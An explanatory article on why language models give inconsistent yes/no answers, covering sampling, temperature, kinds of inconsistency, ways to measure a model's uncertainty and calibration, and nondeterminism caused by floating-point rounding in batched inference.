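# Do inconsistent yes/no answers from language models show uncertainty or failures of reasoning?

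## What counts as an inconsistent answer, and what could explain it?

Large language models sometimes change their answer when a yes/no question is repeated or reworded, or give the same answer to a question and its negation. Developers and researchers ask models for many yes/no verdicts: whether a post breaks a rule, whether another model's answer is correct, whether an action is morally acceptable. Most ask once and take the answer as the model's judgment. This is risky, as Huang points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). If a model answers yes both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it, neither answer alone reveals a verdict.

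A model may contradict itself in this way because it is unsure, so that each answer is effectively a coin toss. It may also have the relevant facts but be unable to reason from them. Two less obvious explanations are that the question has no single right answer, or that its phrasing prompts a particular word regardless of content. Telling these explanations apart requires some understanding of how a model comes to answer yes.

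### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about a third of the time.

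The program divides every score by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below one increases the differences between scores, and a temperature above one reduces them. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely.

For a yes/no question, only the probabilities of yes and no matter much. Rescaling them to sum to one gives the yes-probability for that exact wording. Suppose it is 0.6 at a temperature of one, so the odds of yes against no are 1.5 to 1. Sampling will then return no in about four runs out of ten. Temperature raises the odds to the power of one over the temperature, so the yes-probability rises to 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.1, although the model's underlying scores stay the same. How often a model contradicts itself when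 a question is repeated therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter picks, and a low temperature can hide the fact that yes and no were nearly tied.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because the program samples each token of this reasoning too, two runs can reach the final yes or no by different routes and with different probabilities. Experimenters also cannot always control the settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and users cannot turn off thinking on Claude Opus 5.5. There are several ways to estimate the probability that such a model will answer yes, but none is perfect.

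### Kinds of inconsistency

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of consistency. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a review of work from 2019 to 2025, found that researchers tend to define the term to suit their own study, define it very broadly, or leave it undefined. Most conflicts between yes/no answers fall into four kinds.

*Repeat instability* means giving different answers to the identical prompt on different runs. For example, a model might answer "Are cats mammals?" with yes on one run and no on the next. Sampling is the obvious cause, but *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) also lists rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic and other sources of non-determinism. Greedy decoding should give the same output every time, but in practice it sometimes doesn't.

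*Wording instability* means giving different answers to prompts that mean the same but differ in phrasing or layout, such as answering yes to "Are cats mammals?" and no to "Do cats belong to the mammals?" If a paraphrase changes the meaning, a consistent model can look inconsistent. To guard against this, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) filtered the paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers* twice, once with a language model as judge and once with a program that tests whether each version entails the other. They then had people check about 1,250 of the pairs.

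*Negation inconsistency* means accepting both a statement and its negation, or rejecting both. For example, a model accepts both if it answers yes to "Are cats mammals?" and yes to "Is it false that cats are mammals?" Probabilities can also be inconsistent, since those for a claim and its negation should sum to one. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, measure this inconsistency as the sum minus one, so a model that reports 0.7 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation is off by 0.2. Something similar happens when a question calls for a word instead of a yes or no. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that models often repeat their original answer after such a question is negated.

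Single answers are a poor guide to negation inconsistency. Suppose a model has a yes-probability of 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation. These probabilities are consistent because they sum to one. But if an experimenter samples one answer to each, both will be yes 24% of the time and both will be no another 24%. The model contradicts itself in 48% of pairs, which is also how often two runs of the original question would disagree. Studies of contradictions therefore need to compare their results with a noise floor, the amount of disagreement produced by repeating the same question. Imel and Qi make the same point about probabilities that a model states as numbers, where the averages for a claim and its complement can sum to one even though individual pairs do not.

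The last kind is a contradiction between answers to different but logically related questions. A model might answer yes to "Are all mammals vertebrates?" and "Are cats mammals?", then no to "Are cats vertebrates?" *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general constraints. Under implication, anyone who accepts p, and accepts that p implies q, must accept q. Under transitivity, if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. Ahn and Yin studied a problem related to negation inconsistency that involves a whole set of options. They asked GPT-4 for the largest whole number n for which 101 times n² does not exceed 10,000, with the numbers from 7 to 11 as choices. It correctly gave 9 when asked for the correct options, but listed 9, 10 and 11 when asked for the incorrect ones, rejecting its own answer and leaving out 7 and 8.

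The line between rewording and logic is less clear than these definitions suggest. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built families of questions in which each member is a controlled rewrite of the same base question. One base question states that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. Another version replaces the rule with its contrapositive, that a dry ground means no rain. The two rules are logically equivalent, but the second version takes an extra step, because the solver has to see that a dry ground would contradict the rain. A model that fails only on that version has arguably failed at the inference rather than the phrasing. Gu and Chen found that such logical rewrites caused more trouble than a plain change to the passive voice, at least in the weaker of their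 models.

A model can show one kind of inconsistency without the others. A program that answers yes to every question gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded, but it contradicts itself whenever it is asked about both a claim and its negation. Ahn and Yin found a less extreme version of this in Llama-3 and Falcon, which were fairly stable under repetition and rewording but gave badly conflicting answers when asked for the correct and then the incorrect options. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that reports a probability of 0.5 for every claim satisfies the sum-to-one rule, but its answers can't help anyone tell true claims from false ones.

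*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models change their answers after a user objects, "You are wrong". A change of this kind is a different case, because the objection adds something new to the conversation.

### Three questions and four explanations

Three questions will serve as illustrations, without any claim about how a particular model answers them:

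- "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?"
- "Was the composer Louise Farrenc born before 1805?"
- "Did the Eiffel Tower open before the Titanic sank?"

*Ignorance*, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, means that a question has one right answer and the model doesn't know it. This is the natural explanation for inconsistent answers to the Farrenc question. Farrenc was born in 1804, so the answer is yes, but few texts mention the date, and a model that hasn't learned it can only guess from the period in which she worked. More information would remove this uncertainty.

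Faghih and colleagues found that models often gave the right answer to at least one paraphrase of a question they had otherwise got wrong, and infer that the models had the knowledge but retrieved it unevenly. This is plausible for the open-ended questions in their study, since a model is unlikely to guess an obscure name. The inference is weaker for yes/no questions, because a model that guesses independently at random on each of five wordings will be right at least once 31 times out of 32.

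The question about the Dark Ages is a case of *ambiguity*. A question is ambiguous when it has more than one reasonable reading, or when the evidence supports both answers, so that even a fully informed person could say yes or no. "Dark Ages" can be an old label for the period, a remark about how few written records survive from its early centuries, or a claim of cultural decline that most historians now reject. Someone could defend a yes on one reading and a no on another.

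A model's answers alone may not show whether a question is ambiguous or the model doesn't know the answer. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) makes a related distinction for puzzles that allow "unknown" as an answer. Sometimes "unknown" is correct and reflects the question itself, because the premises entail neither a statement nor its negation. At other times it reflects the model's uncertainty or caution, even though one of the two does follow.

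*Response-form bias* is a tendency to favor a word, a printed position or the affirmative verdict regardless of what the question asks. It can affect answers to any of the three questions. If the third is reversed to "Did the Titanic sink before the Eiffel Tower opened?", the right answer changes from yes to no, but a model with a strong enough bias toward yes will accept both versions. Huang separates three things that coincide in an ordinary yes: the verdict, the word "yes" and the position of that word in the printed list of options. A bias toward any of them may explain a contradiction between the two versions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) describe a further problem with ordinary English in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. A question that begins "Is it not probable that..." can sound as if the asker expects a yes. They used "Is it false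 that..." to avoid this, but most of the 29 models they tested still leaned toward one answer regardless of the logic.

That leaves *reasoning failure*, where the model gives the needed premises correctly and consistently but does not draw the conclusion that follows from them. The Eiffel Tower question is a good test for this because both dates, 1889 and 1912, are famous, and the model only has to compare them. If a model gets the order wrong and also wavers between 1889 and some later date for the tower, it may not know when the tower opened. A wrong or contradictory answer to the combined question is therefore weak evidence about reasoning until someone has asked the model for the two dates separately.

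### Why the explanations overlap, and why it matters which one applies

More than one of these can contribute to the same contradiction. For example, a phrasing might multiply the odds of yes by 1.5. If the model doesn't know when Farrenc was born and starts with a 0.45 probability of yes, the phrasing raises it to 0.55, and yes becomes the more probable answer. If the model knows the date well and the right answer is no, the probability of yes might rise only from 0.05 to 0.07, so no remains more probable. In the first case, ignorance makes the two answers almost equally probable and response-form bias determines which is more probable, so both contribute to the contradiction.

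Reasoning failure and uncertainty can also occur together. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) distinguishes two ways a written chain of reasoning goes wrong. In committed failure, the model commits to a wrong path early. In persistent uncertainty, it never settles on a path, and the signs of doubt build up to the end. A model can therefore reason badly with or without appearing unsure, which is one reason "uncertain or irrational?" is a poor way to put the choice.

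The remedies, however, differ. A model that lacks a fact should abstain or look it up. A model that faces an ambiguous question should ask what the user means or answer each reading separately. Asking a user to clarify the Farrenc question would be pointless, and so would abstaining on the Eiffel Tower when the model has both dates. Response-form bias calls for rebalancing the wording, for instance by asking about both the claim and its negation and averaging the first probability with one minus the second. Imel and Qi note that this restores consistency by construction. It adds no knowledge, however, since a model that reports 0.9 for a claim and 0.9 for its negation ends up at exactly 0.5. Rebalancing also has to target the right bias. Swapping the printed order of "yes" and "no" cancels a preference for a position, but Huang found that some recent models favor the affirmative verdict itself,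 which cannot be removed by changing the words or their order.

Of the possible explanations for inconsistent answers, only reasoning failure calls for better reasoning, and even then more reasoning effort can make some answers worse. When Gu and Chen raised the reasoning setting on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it became much better at stacked negations, but it also began to answer "Cannot be determined" to many questions about "all" and "some" whose premises did determine the answer.

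## How is a model's uncertainty about a yes or no measured?

Experimenters measure a model's uncertainty about a yes or no by getting a probability from it, because a single answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving the other one. Common methods use the probabilities of the first answer token, the share of yes answers over many runs, or a number that the model states. These methods can give very different results for the same question, so a claim that the model is unsure is hard to interpret unless it names the method used.

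### The first-token readout

An experimenter might ask a model whether Louise Farrenc was born before 1805 and tell it to answer yes or no. The experimenter then collects the probabilities of every possible next token before the program picks one. "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are separate tokens, as are versions with a space in front, so the experimenter has to add up the probabilities of all the spellings of each answer.

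Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.42 and "yes" 0.06, for a total of 0.48, while "No" has 0.30 and "no" 0.02, for a total of 0.32. The other 0.20 belongs to tokens such as "The" or "Louise" that would begin a sentence. Rescaling gives

yes-probability = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60.

Researchers should also record the leftover 0.20, because rescaling hides it. If the totals were 0.0006 and 0.0004, the yes-probability would still be 0.60, even though the model would almost never begin its reply with either word. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) points out that the rescaled score compares two strings and is not the overall probability of a yes.

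In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), models had to label patients HIGH or LOW. The spellings of those two words together received at least 0.999 of the probability on average and never less than 0.98, so rescaling the probabilities of the two answers to sum to 1 changes almost nothing. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) excludes a result from any analysis that needs the full distribution if the valid answers receive less than 0.90 of the probability.

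The list of spellings also has to be chosen carefully. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three small open models judge their own solutions to math problems with a yes or no. A loose rule for tokens starting with "no" matched 765 tokens in the vocabulary of one of the models, Gemma 3, including "not" and "November". The loose rule made almost no difference to their results, and neither did using only the 20 most probable tokens, which is all that some commercial services return.

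A more serious problem is that the first token may not match the answer the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, on multiple-choice questions, first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. This is especially worrying on sensitive topics, where a model may begin a refusal. Experimenters who use first-token probabilities should therefore let the model finish at least some of its answers and check that these match the first-token results.

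### Entropy, margin and log-odds

Once there is a yes-probability p, three formulas express how uncertain it is:

- Binary entropy, in bits: H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
- Margin: |p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|
- Log-odds: ln(p / (1 − p))

| Yes-probability | Entropy (bits) | Margin | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
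| 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 3.89 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

Entropy is highest when p = 0.5, where margin and log-odds are both zero. The log-odds are negative when p is below 0.5, while entropy and margin are the same for p and 1 − p. If you ignore the sign of the log-odds, all three measures rank questions by uncertainty in the same order.

The margin and the log-odds space probabilities differently, which matters near the ends of the scale. When the probability of yes rises from 0.98 to 0.999, the margin barely moves, but the odds go from 49:1 to 999:1. Most of the data can lie near the ends. In Gulati and Wunder's six combinations of model and dataset, between 68% and 96% of the yes-probabilities were within 0.02 of zero or one. Log-odds are also the natural scale for the effect of a phrasing, because a phrasing that multiplies the odds of yes by 1.5 adds 0.41 to the log-odds whatever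 the starting point.

### Counting answers over repeated runs

The second readout needs no access to token probabilities. The experimenter runs the identical prompt many times and divides the number of yes answers by the number of runs. This fraction estimates the probability of a yes at the temperature used. Its standard error for K runs is the square root of p(1 − p)/K, where p is the true probability of a yes. If p is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15 for ten runs and 0.05 for a hundred. Ten identical answers are weaker evidence of certainty than they look, since a model with a yes-probability of 0.74 will answer yes ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

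Semantic entropy is a version of this readout for open-ended answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so a second model groups the sampled answers by meaning, and the experimenter computes the entropy over the groups. For a yes/no question, the groups are yes and no, so semantic entropy is the binary entropy of the answer counts. Seven yeses and three noes give H(0.7), or 0.88 bits. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) make the same simplification in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* for questions with a fixed list of answers.

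If some replies are "it depends", they form a third group, and the entropy can exceed one bit. For example, six yeses, two noes and two "it depends" give 1.37 bits. Small samples also make the estimated entropy too low on average. A model equally likely to answer yes or no has an entropy of one bit, but two runs will agree half the time and give an estimate of zero, so the average estimate from two runs is only half a bit.

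### Asking the model for a number

The third readout is to ask the model for a confidence between 0 and 100 along with its answer. The number usually refers to the answer given, so a confidence of 80 in a no corresponds to a yes-probability of 0.2. A related method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of "yes" from the first token. This is a first-token readout of a new yes/no question, so any bias toward the word "yes" can affect it too.

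A model's stated confidence also varies between runs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between a model's confidence ratings on two runs with the same questions and answers, where the second run supplied the answers in the prompt. One rating per question is therefore a noisy measurement, and averaging several would help.

### Why written reasoning can hide uncertainty

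When a model writes out its reasoning, the reasoning usually reaches a conclusion before the final yes or no. The probability of the answer token is then the probability of yes given both the question and that particular reasoning. *PiCSAR* (2025) writes the probability of a complete run as the probability of the reasoning times the probability of the answer given the reasoning. The second factor can be close to one even when the reasoning was improbable.

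To get the probability of yes for the question alone, one has to average over the reasoning that the model might have written:

P(yes | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(yes | question, reasoning),

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning. Nobody can list them all, but independent runs sample them in proportion to their probability, so averaging over runs gives an estimate. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses the same idea.

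Suppose a model answers the Farrenc question ten times. In six runs its reasoning arrives at 1804, and the probability of "yes" at the final token is 0.99. In the other four it arrives at a later date, and the probability is 0.01. Any single run would suggest that the model was sure, but the average probability of "yes" across the ten runs is about 0.60.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a fact-checking task in which the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning and then gave one of four possible verdicts. Over 279 responses, the probability of the verdict token had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. When another hosting service ran the same model on the same prompts, also with greedy decoding, the verdict differed in 22% of cases. A token probability near 1 can therefore coexist with considerable disagreement between runs, although a comparison of one model on two services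 doesn't show how often repeated runs disagree in general.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) investigated why this happens in models that answer questions about images. They scored each confidence measure by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On one set of questions, the probability of the answer tokens scored 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. They then blanked out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputed the probability of the same answer. This raised the score to 0.48, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Much of the apparent certainty therefore came from the model having already written the answer in its reasoning.

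Agreement across ten runs did better. Its score rose from 0.35 to 0.68 on visual math problems when the model reasoned, but fell from 0.53 to 0.26 on identifying pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy. Token probabilities are inflated on text questions too. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that language models became more confident when they reasoned before answering, and that the increase was larger when the answer was wrong.

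### Doubt within a wording and disagreement between wordings

This gives a yes-probability for only one wording of the question. With several wordings, the total uncertainty combines how unsure the model is when it answers each one and how much its yes-probability varies between wordings.

Call the yes-probabilities for n wordings p₁ to pₙ and their average p̄. For a negated wording, use one minus the yes-probability. The distance of one wording from the average can be measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

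D(pᵢ, p̄) = pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / p̄) + (1 − pᵢ) log₂((1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p̄)).

Writing each logarithm of a ratio as a difference gives

D(pᵢ, p̄) = −H(pᵢ) − pᵢ log₂ p̄ − (1 − pᵢ) log₂(1 − p̄).

Now average over the wordings. The average of pᵢ is p̄, so the last two terms become −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄), which is H(p̄). Rearranging,

H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + average of D(pᵢ, p̄).

The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is the uncertainty within wordings, and the second term is the disagreement between wordings. The disagreement is never negative and is zero only when every wording has the same probability of yes.

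Suppose four wordings of a question give yes-probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.02. The average is 0.5, and the entropy of that average, which is the total uncertainty, is 1 bit. The individual entropies are 0.14, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.14, which average to about 0.17. The remaining 0.83 bits come from disagreement between wordings, since the model strongly favors yes for the first two and no for the last two.

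If all four wordings give 0.5 instead, the total is again 1 bit, but each wording's entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. The model gives yes and no equal probability however the question is worded.

An experimenter who samples only one answer per wording can't reliably tell these two cases apart. Two yeses and two noes will come up about 90% of the time in the first case and 37.5% of the time in the second. A calculation from single answers also treats the uncertainty within each wording as zero, since one answer has no spread, and counts all the measured uncertainty as disagreement between wordings. A tied model would then look like one whose answers depend on phrasing. The experimenter needs either a token probability or repeated runs for each wording, and needs the repeated runs if the model reasons.

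The same arithmetic works for anything that varies between prompts, but the meaning of the result depends on what varies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, describe a method that generates several clarifications of an unclear prompt and measures the disagreement between the resulting answers. Disagreement between clarifications suggests that the question was ambiguous, while disagreement between paraphrases suggests sensitivity to phrasing, assuming the paraphrases mean the same thing. The uncertainty within wordings doesn't separate ignorance from ambiguity. The split also doesn't detect an error that all the wordings share. For example, if four wordings each give "yes" a probability of 0.98, both kinds of uncertainty are low even if the right answer is no.

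### Calibration and AUROC

Whether a readout is good depends on what it is used for. The two standard tests both require known correct answers, so neither works for a question such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages.

A readout is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

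Calibration is a property of a group of answers, so a single yes-probability, such as 0.6 on the Farrenc question, can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without using any information about the individual questions, by giving a yes-probability of 0.5 every time on a test where half the right answers are yes.

*AUROC* measures how well the readout separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.6, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, squaring them all would ruin good calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. For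 the same reason, ranking by entropy, margin or the size of the log-odds gives the same AUROC.

Reducing a probability to a yes or no loses most of the ranking. When Qwen2.5 judged its own answers to grade-school math problems, Gulati and Wunder measured an AUROC of 0.58 from its yes/no verdicts and 0.87 from its yes-probabilities. They also show that AUROC is effectively an average over every possible cutoff, so it can hide differences at the cutoff that matters. A classifier they trained on the model's internal activations had about the same AUROC as the yes-probability, but when each method picked out the most doubtful 5% of answers, the classifier caught a share of all the errors that was 9 percentage points higher.

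*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, should produce calibrated probabilities over the meanings of answers when the model can anticipate what it is likely to answer. The theory does not predict this calibration after reinforcement learning or when the model reasons step by step, both of which apply to most current models. Averaging over wordings can improve calibration. Kissling and colleagues tested how well models picked the true statement from a set of candidates, and for most of the generative models, an average over five paraphrases was better calibrated than the other measures they tried. For the small model Gemma 2B, the calibration error fell from 0.11 with a single wording to 0.03.

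### How much the readouts disagree

Stated confidence tends to be too high. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama model on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that people had typed into a search engine. The model stated an average confidence of about 90% but was right 78% of the time. The AUROC, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.65 for stated confidence, 0.67 for token probability and 0.69 for a combination of token probability and agreement between samples. Each figure comes from 500 to 1,000 questions, so these differences could be due to chance, and none of the three measures identified wrong answers well. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models answering hard questions with ten options were far more overconfident.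 Their stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities, and even further above their accuracy.

The certainty a model expresses also depends on how it is asked. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to choose a number. Models that reason may do better. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that their stated confidence was better calibrated than that of comparable models without reasoning in 33 of 36 comparisons. So reasoning may improve a model's stated confidence while making the token probability of its answer a worse measure of uncertainty.

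The disagreement may arise because the readouts measure different things. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models without reasoning for an answer and a confidence, then let them submit the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities predicted abstention only to the extent that they also separated right from wrong answers. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the better readout can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same, so it is too early to call token probability better in general.

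*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for judging whether a model knows the answer to a question. One used token probability, another used the model's stated confidence, and a third used a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The other three asked the model whether its answer was correct, asked whether it needed more information, or added "none of the above" to the options. For Mistral-7B, the stated-confidence and "none of the above" methods agreed on 54% of questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but on only 7% from HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

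That 7% is alarming, but I think cutoffs explain part of it.

Methods based on a confidence score need a threshold below which the model counts as not knowing, and the usual procedure for setting it sometimes produced extreme values, as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. With those two thresholds, two methods could give every question the same score and still disagree about every question that scored in between. When Zhao and colleagues replaced extreme thresholds with 0.5, the stated-confidence method's results became much more consistent across versions of a prompt.

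The verdict can depend on the prompt as well as the threshold. For a quarter of MMLU questions, shuffling the answer options reversed the token-probability method's verdict on whether Mistral-7B knew the answer. Adding a worked example to the prompt left 99% of the verdicts unchanged, but the model gave the same answer to only 68% of the questions that the method classified as known both times.

All of these comparisons use questions with a known answer, but Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, used situations with known probabilities. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and told them to respond only with the result. Both models answered "heads" every time, with a token probability of about 1.0, or at least 0.998 when the prompt specified a fair coin. The entropy was close to zero, compared with one bit for a fair coin. When asked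 to roll a die, both models always answered 4, and GPT-4.1 gave that answer a probability of over 0.9, compared with 0.17 for a fair die. In conversation, both models could describe the correct probabilities.

A token probability measures how predictable the model's next word is, which can differ completely from how likely the model would say an event is. If a model asked to flip a coin gives "Heads" a high probability, that doesn't show it believes the coin is loaded, because "Heads" is a valid response to the request. Similarly, a probability of 0.99 for "yes" on a yes/no question may not mean the model would say "yes" is 99% likely to be correct.

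## What makes one question receive both a yes and a no?

Chance alone will produce contradictions whenever a program samples its answers. Two runs with a yes-probability of p disagree if one gives yes and the other gives no, which can happen in either order:

P(disagreement) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

If a model answers yes with probability p, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0.50 if p is 0.5, 0.18 if p is 0.9 and 0.02 if p is 0.99, so even a model that gives yes a probability of 0.9 will contradict itself in almost one pair of runs out of five. The chance of a contradiction grows with the number of runs. Over ten runs, the probability of at least one yes and at least one no is 1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 0.65 if p is 0.9 and 0.10 if p is 0.99. A report that a model contradicted itself on a third of questions is therefore hard to interpret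 without the number of runs.

Models differ a lot in how often they give the same answer when asked again. Huang collected answers to 920 identical prompts twice, days or weeks apart, at a temperature of one. The answers matched 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 85.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna. A rate like Luna's would arise if every question had a yes-probability of 0.92, but also if 29% of the questions were exact ties and the model always gave the same answer to the rest, so the rate alone doesn't show how the uncertainty is spread over the questions.

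Lowering the temperature removes much of this disagreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models judging other models' work repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% at a temperature of one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.7 and zero for 11 models that graded essays. The higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated grades, depending on the model. Only one model's grades were fully repeatable at zero.

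### Why answers can change at temperature zero

Because computers round their sums, identical prompts often get different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the program always takes the most probable token. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model adds a huge number of terms to score each token, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different scores.

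A server handles several users' prompts together in a batch, and the software picks an order of addition that suits the size of the batch. The scores for one user's question therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. Many people assume that the order varies because parallel processors finish at random times, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this is mostly wrong, since the same matrix multiplication repeated a thousand times on one chip gives exactly the same result.

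Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical until the 103rd token, where 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers made the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the system ran slower.

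Rounding can reverse a yes or no only if the scores for the two words are nearly tied. For a direct answer with one spelling of each word, the gap between the two scores is the size of the log-odds. If rounding changes this gap by at most 0.1, it can't reverse an answer with log-odds of 2. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested the effect of rounding on a small Qwen model in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* Processing the same text alone a second time changed nothing, but processing it in a batch of 32 changed the most probable token at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of positions where the gap between the top two scores was below 0.05. In a yes/no question, a gap that small would put the probability of yes between about 0.49 and 0.51.

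The range of yes-probabilities in which rounding can change an answer depends on the number format. Many services use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits than the 16-bit format in that test. With bfloat16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found rounding differences eight times as large, almost all of them below 0.375. A difference close to 0.375 could change an answer with a yes-probability between about 0.41 and 0.59. With 32-bit numbers, they found no changes. They also found that the differences happened to vanish for some lengths of text, so an experimenter might get perfectly repeatable results on one set of prompts but not on a set of shorter ones.

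Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined the probabilities over 50 runs. Rounding moved them noticeably when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly at all when they were near zero or one, even though the underlying scores moved by similar amounts throughout. This happens because the softmax function turns a small change ε in the log-odds into a change of about p(1 − p)ε in the yes-probability p. A log-odds change of 0.1 therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.025 but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.001. When the program samples a one-word answer, a shift of 0.025 matters little because sampling already produces far more disagreement.

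*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens across five open models. In four of the models, the replacement was always one of the top three candidates. In the fifth, a model trained to reason, about a tenth of the replacements came from outside the top 50, so a near tie doesn't explain every change.

Rates this low make a flip unlikely when the whole reply is one token, but not when the model writes its reasoning first. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, a 300-token explanation would have a 78% chance of changing somewhere. Most of these changes are harmless, like the two ways of giving Feynman's birthplace, but some may lead the reasoning to a different conclusion. The near tie between tokens that causes the flip can therefore be anywhere in the reasoning, and the final yes or no may have a probability close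 to one in both runs.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each at temperature zero. One task, which had two possible answers, was to decide whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. The models gave the same final answer in all ten runs on between 84.8% and 99.6% of these questions. On college mathematics questions with four options, the range was 7% to 89%. Models that wrote longer replies were less consistent.

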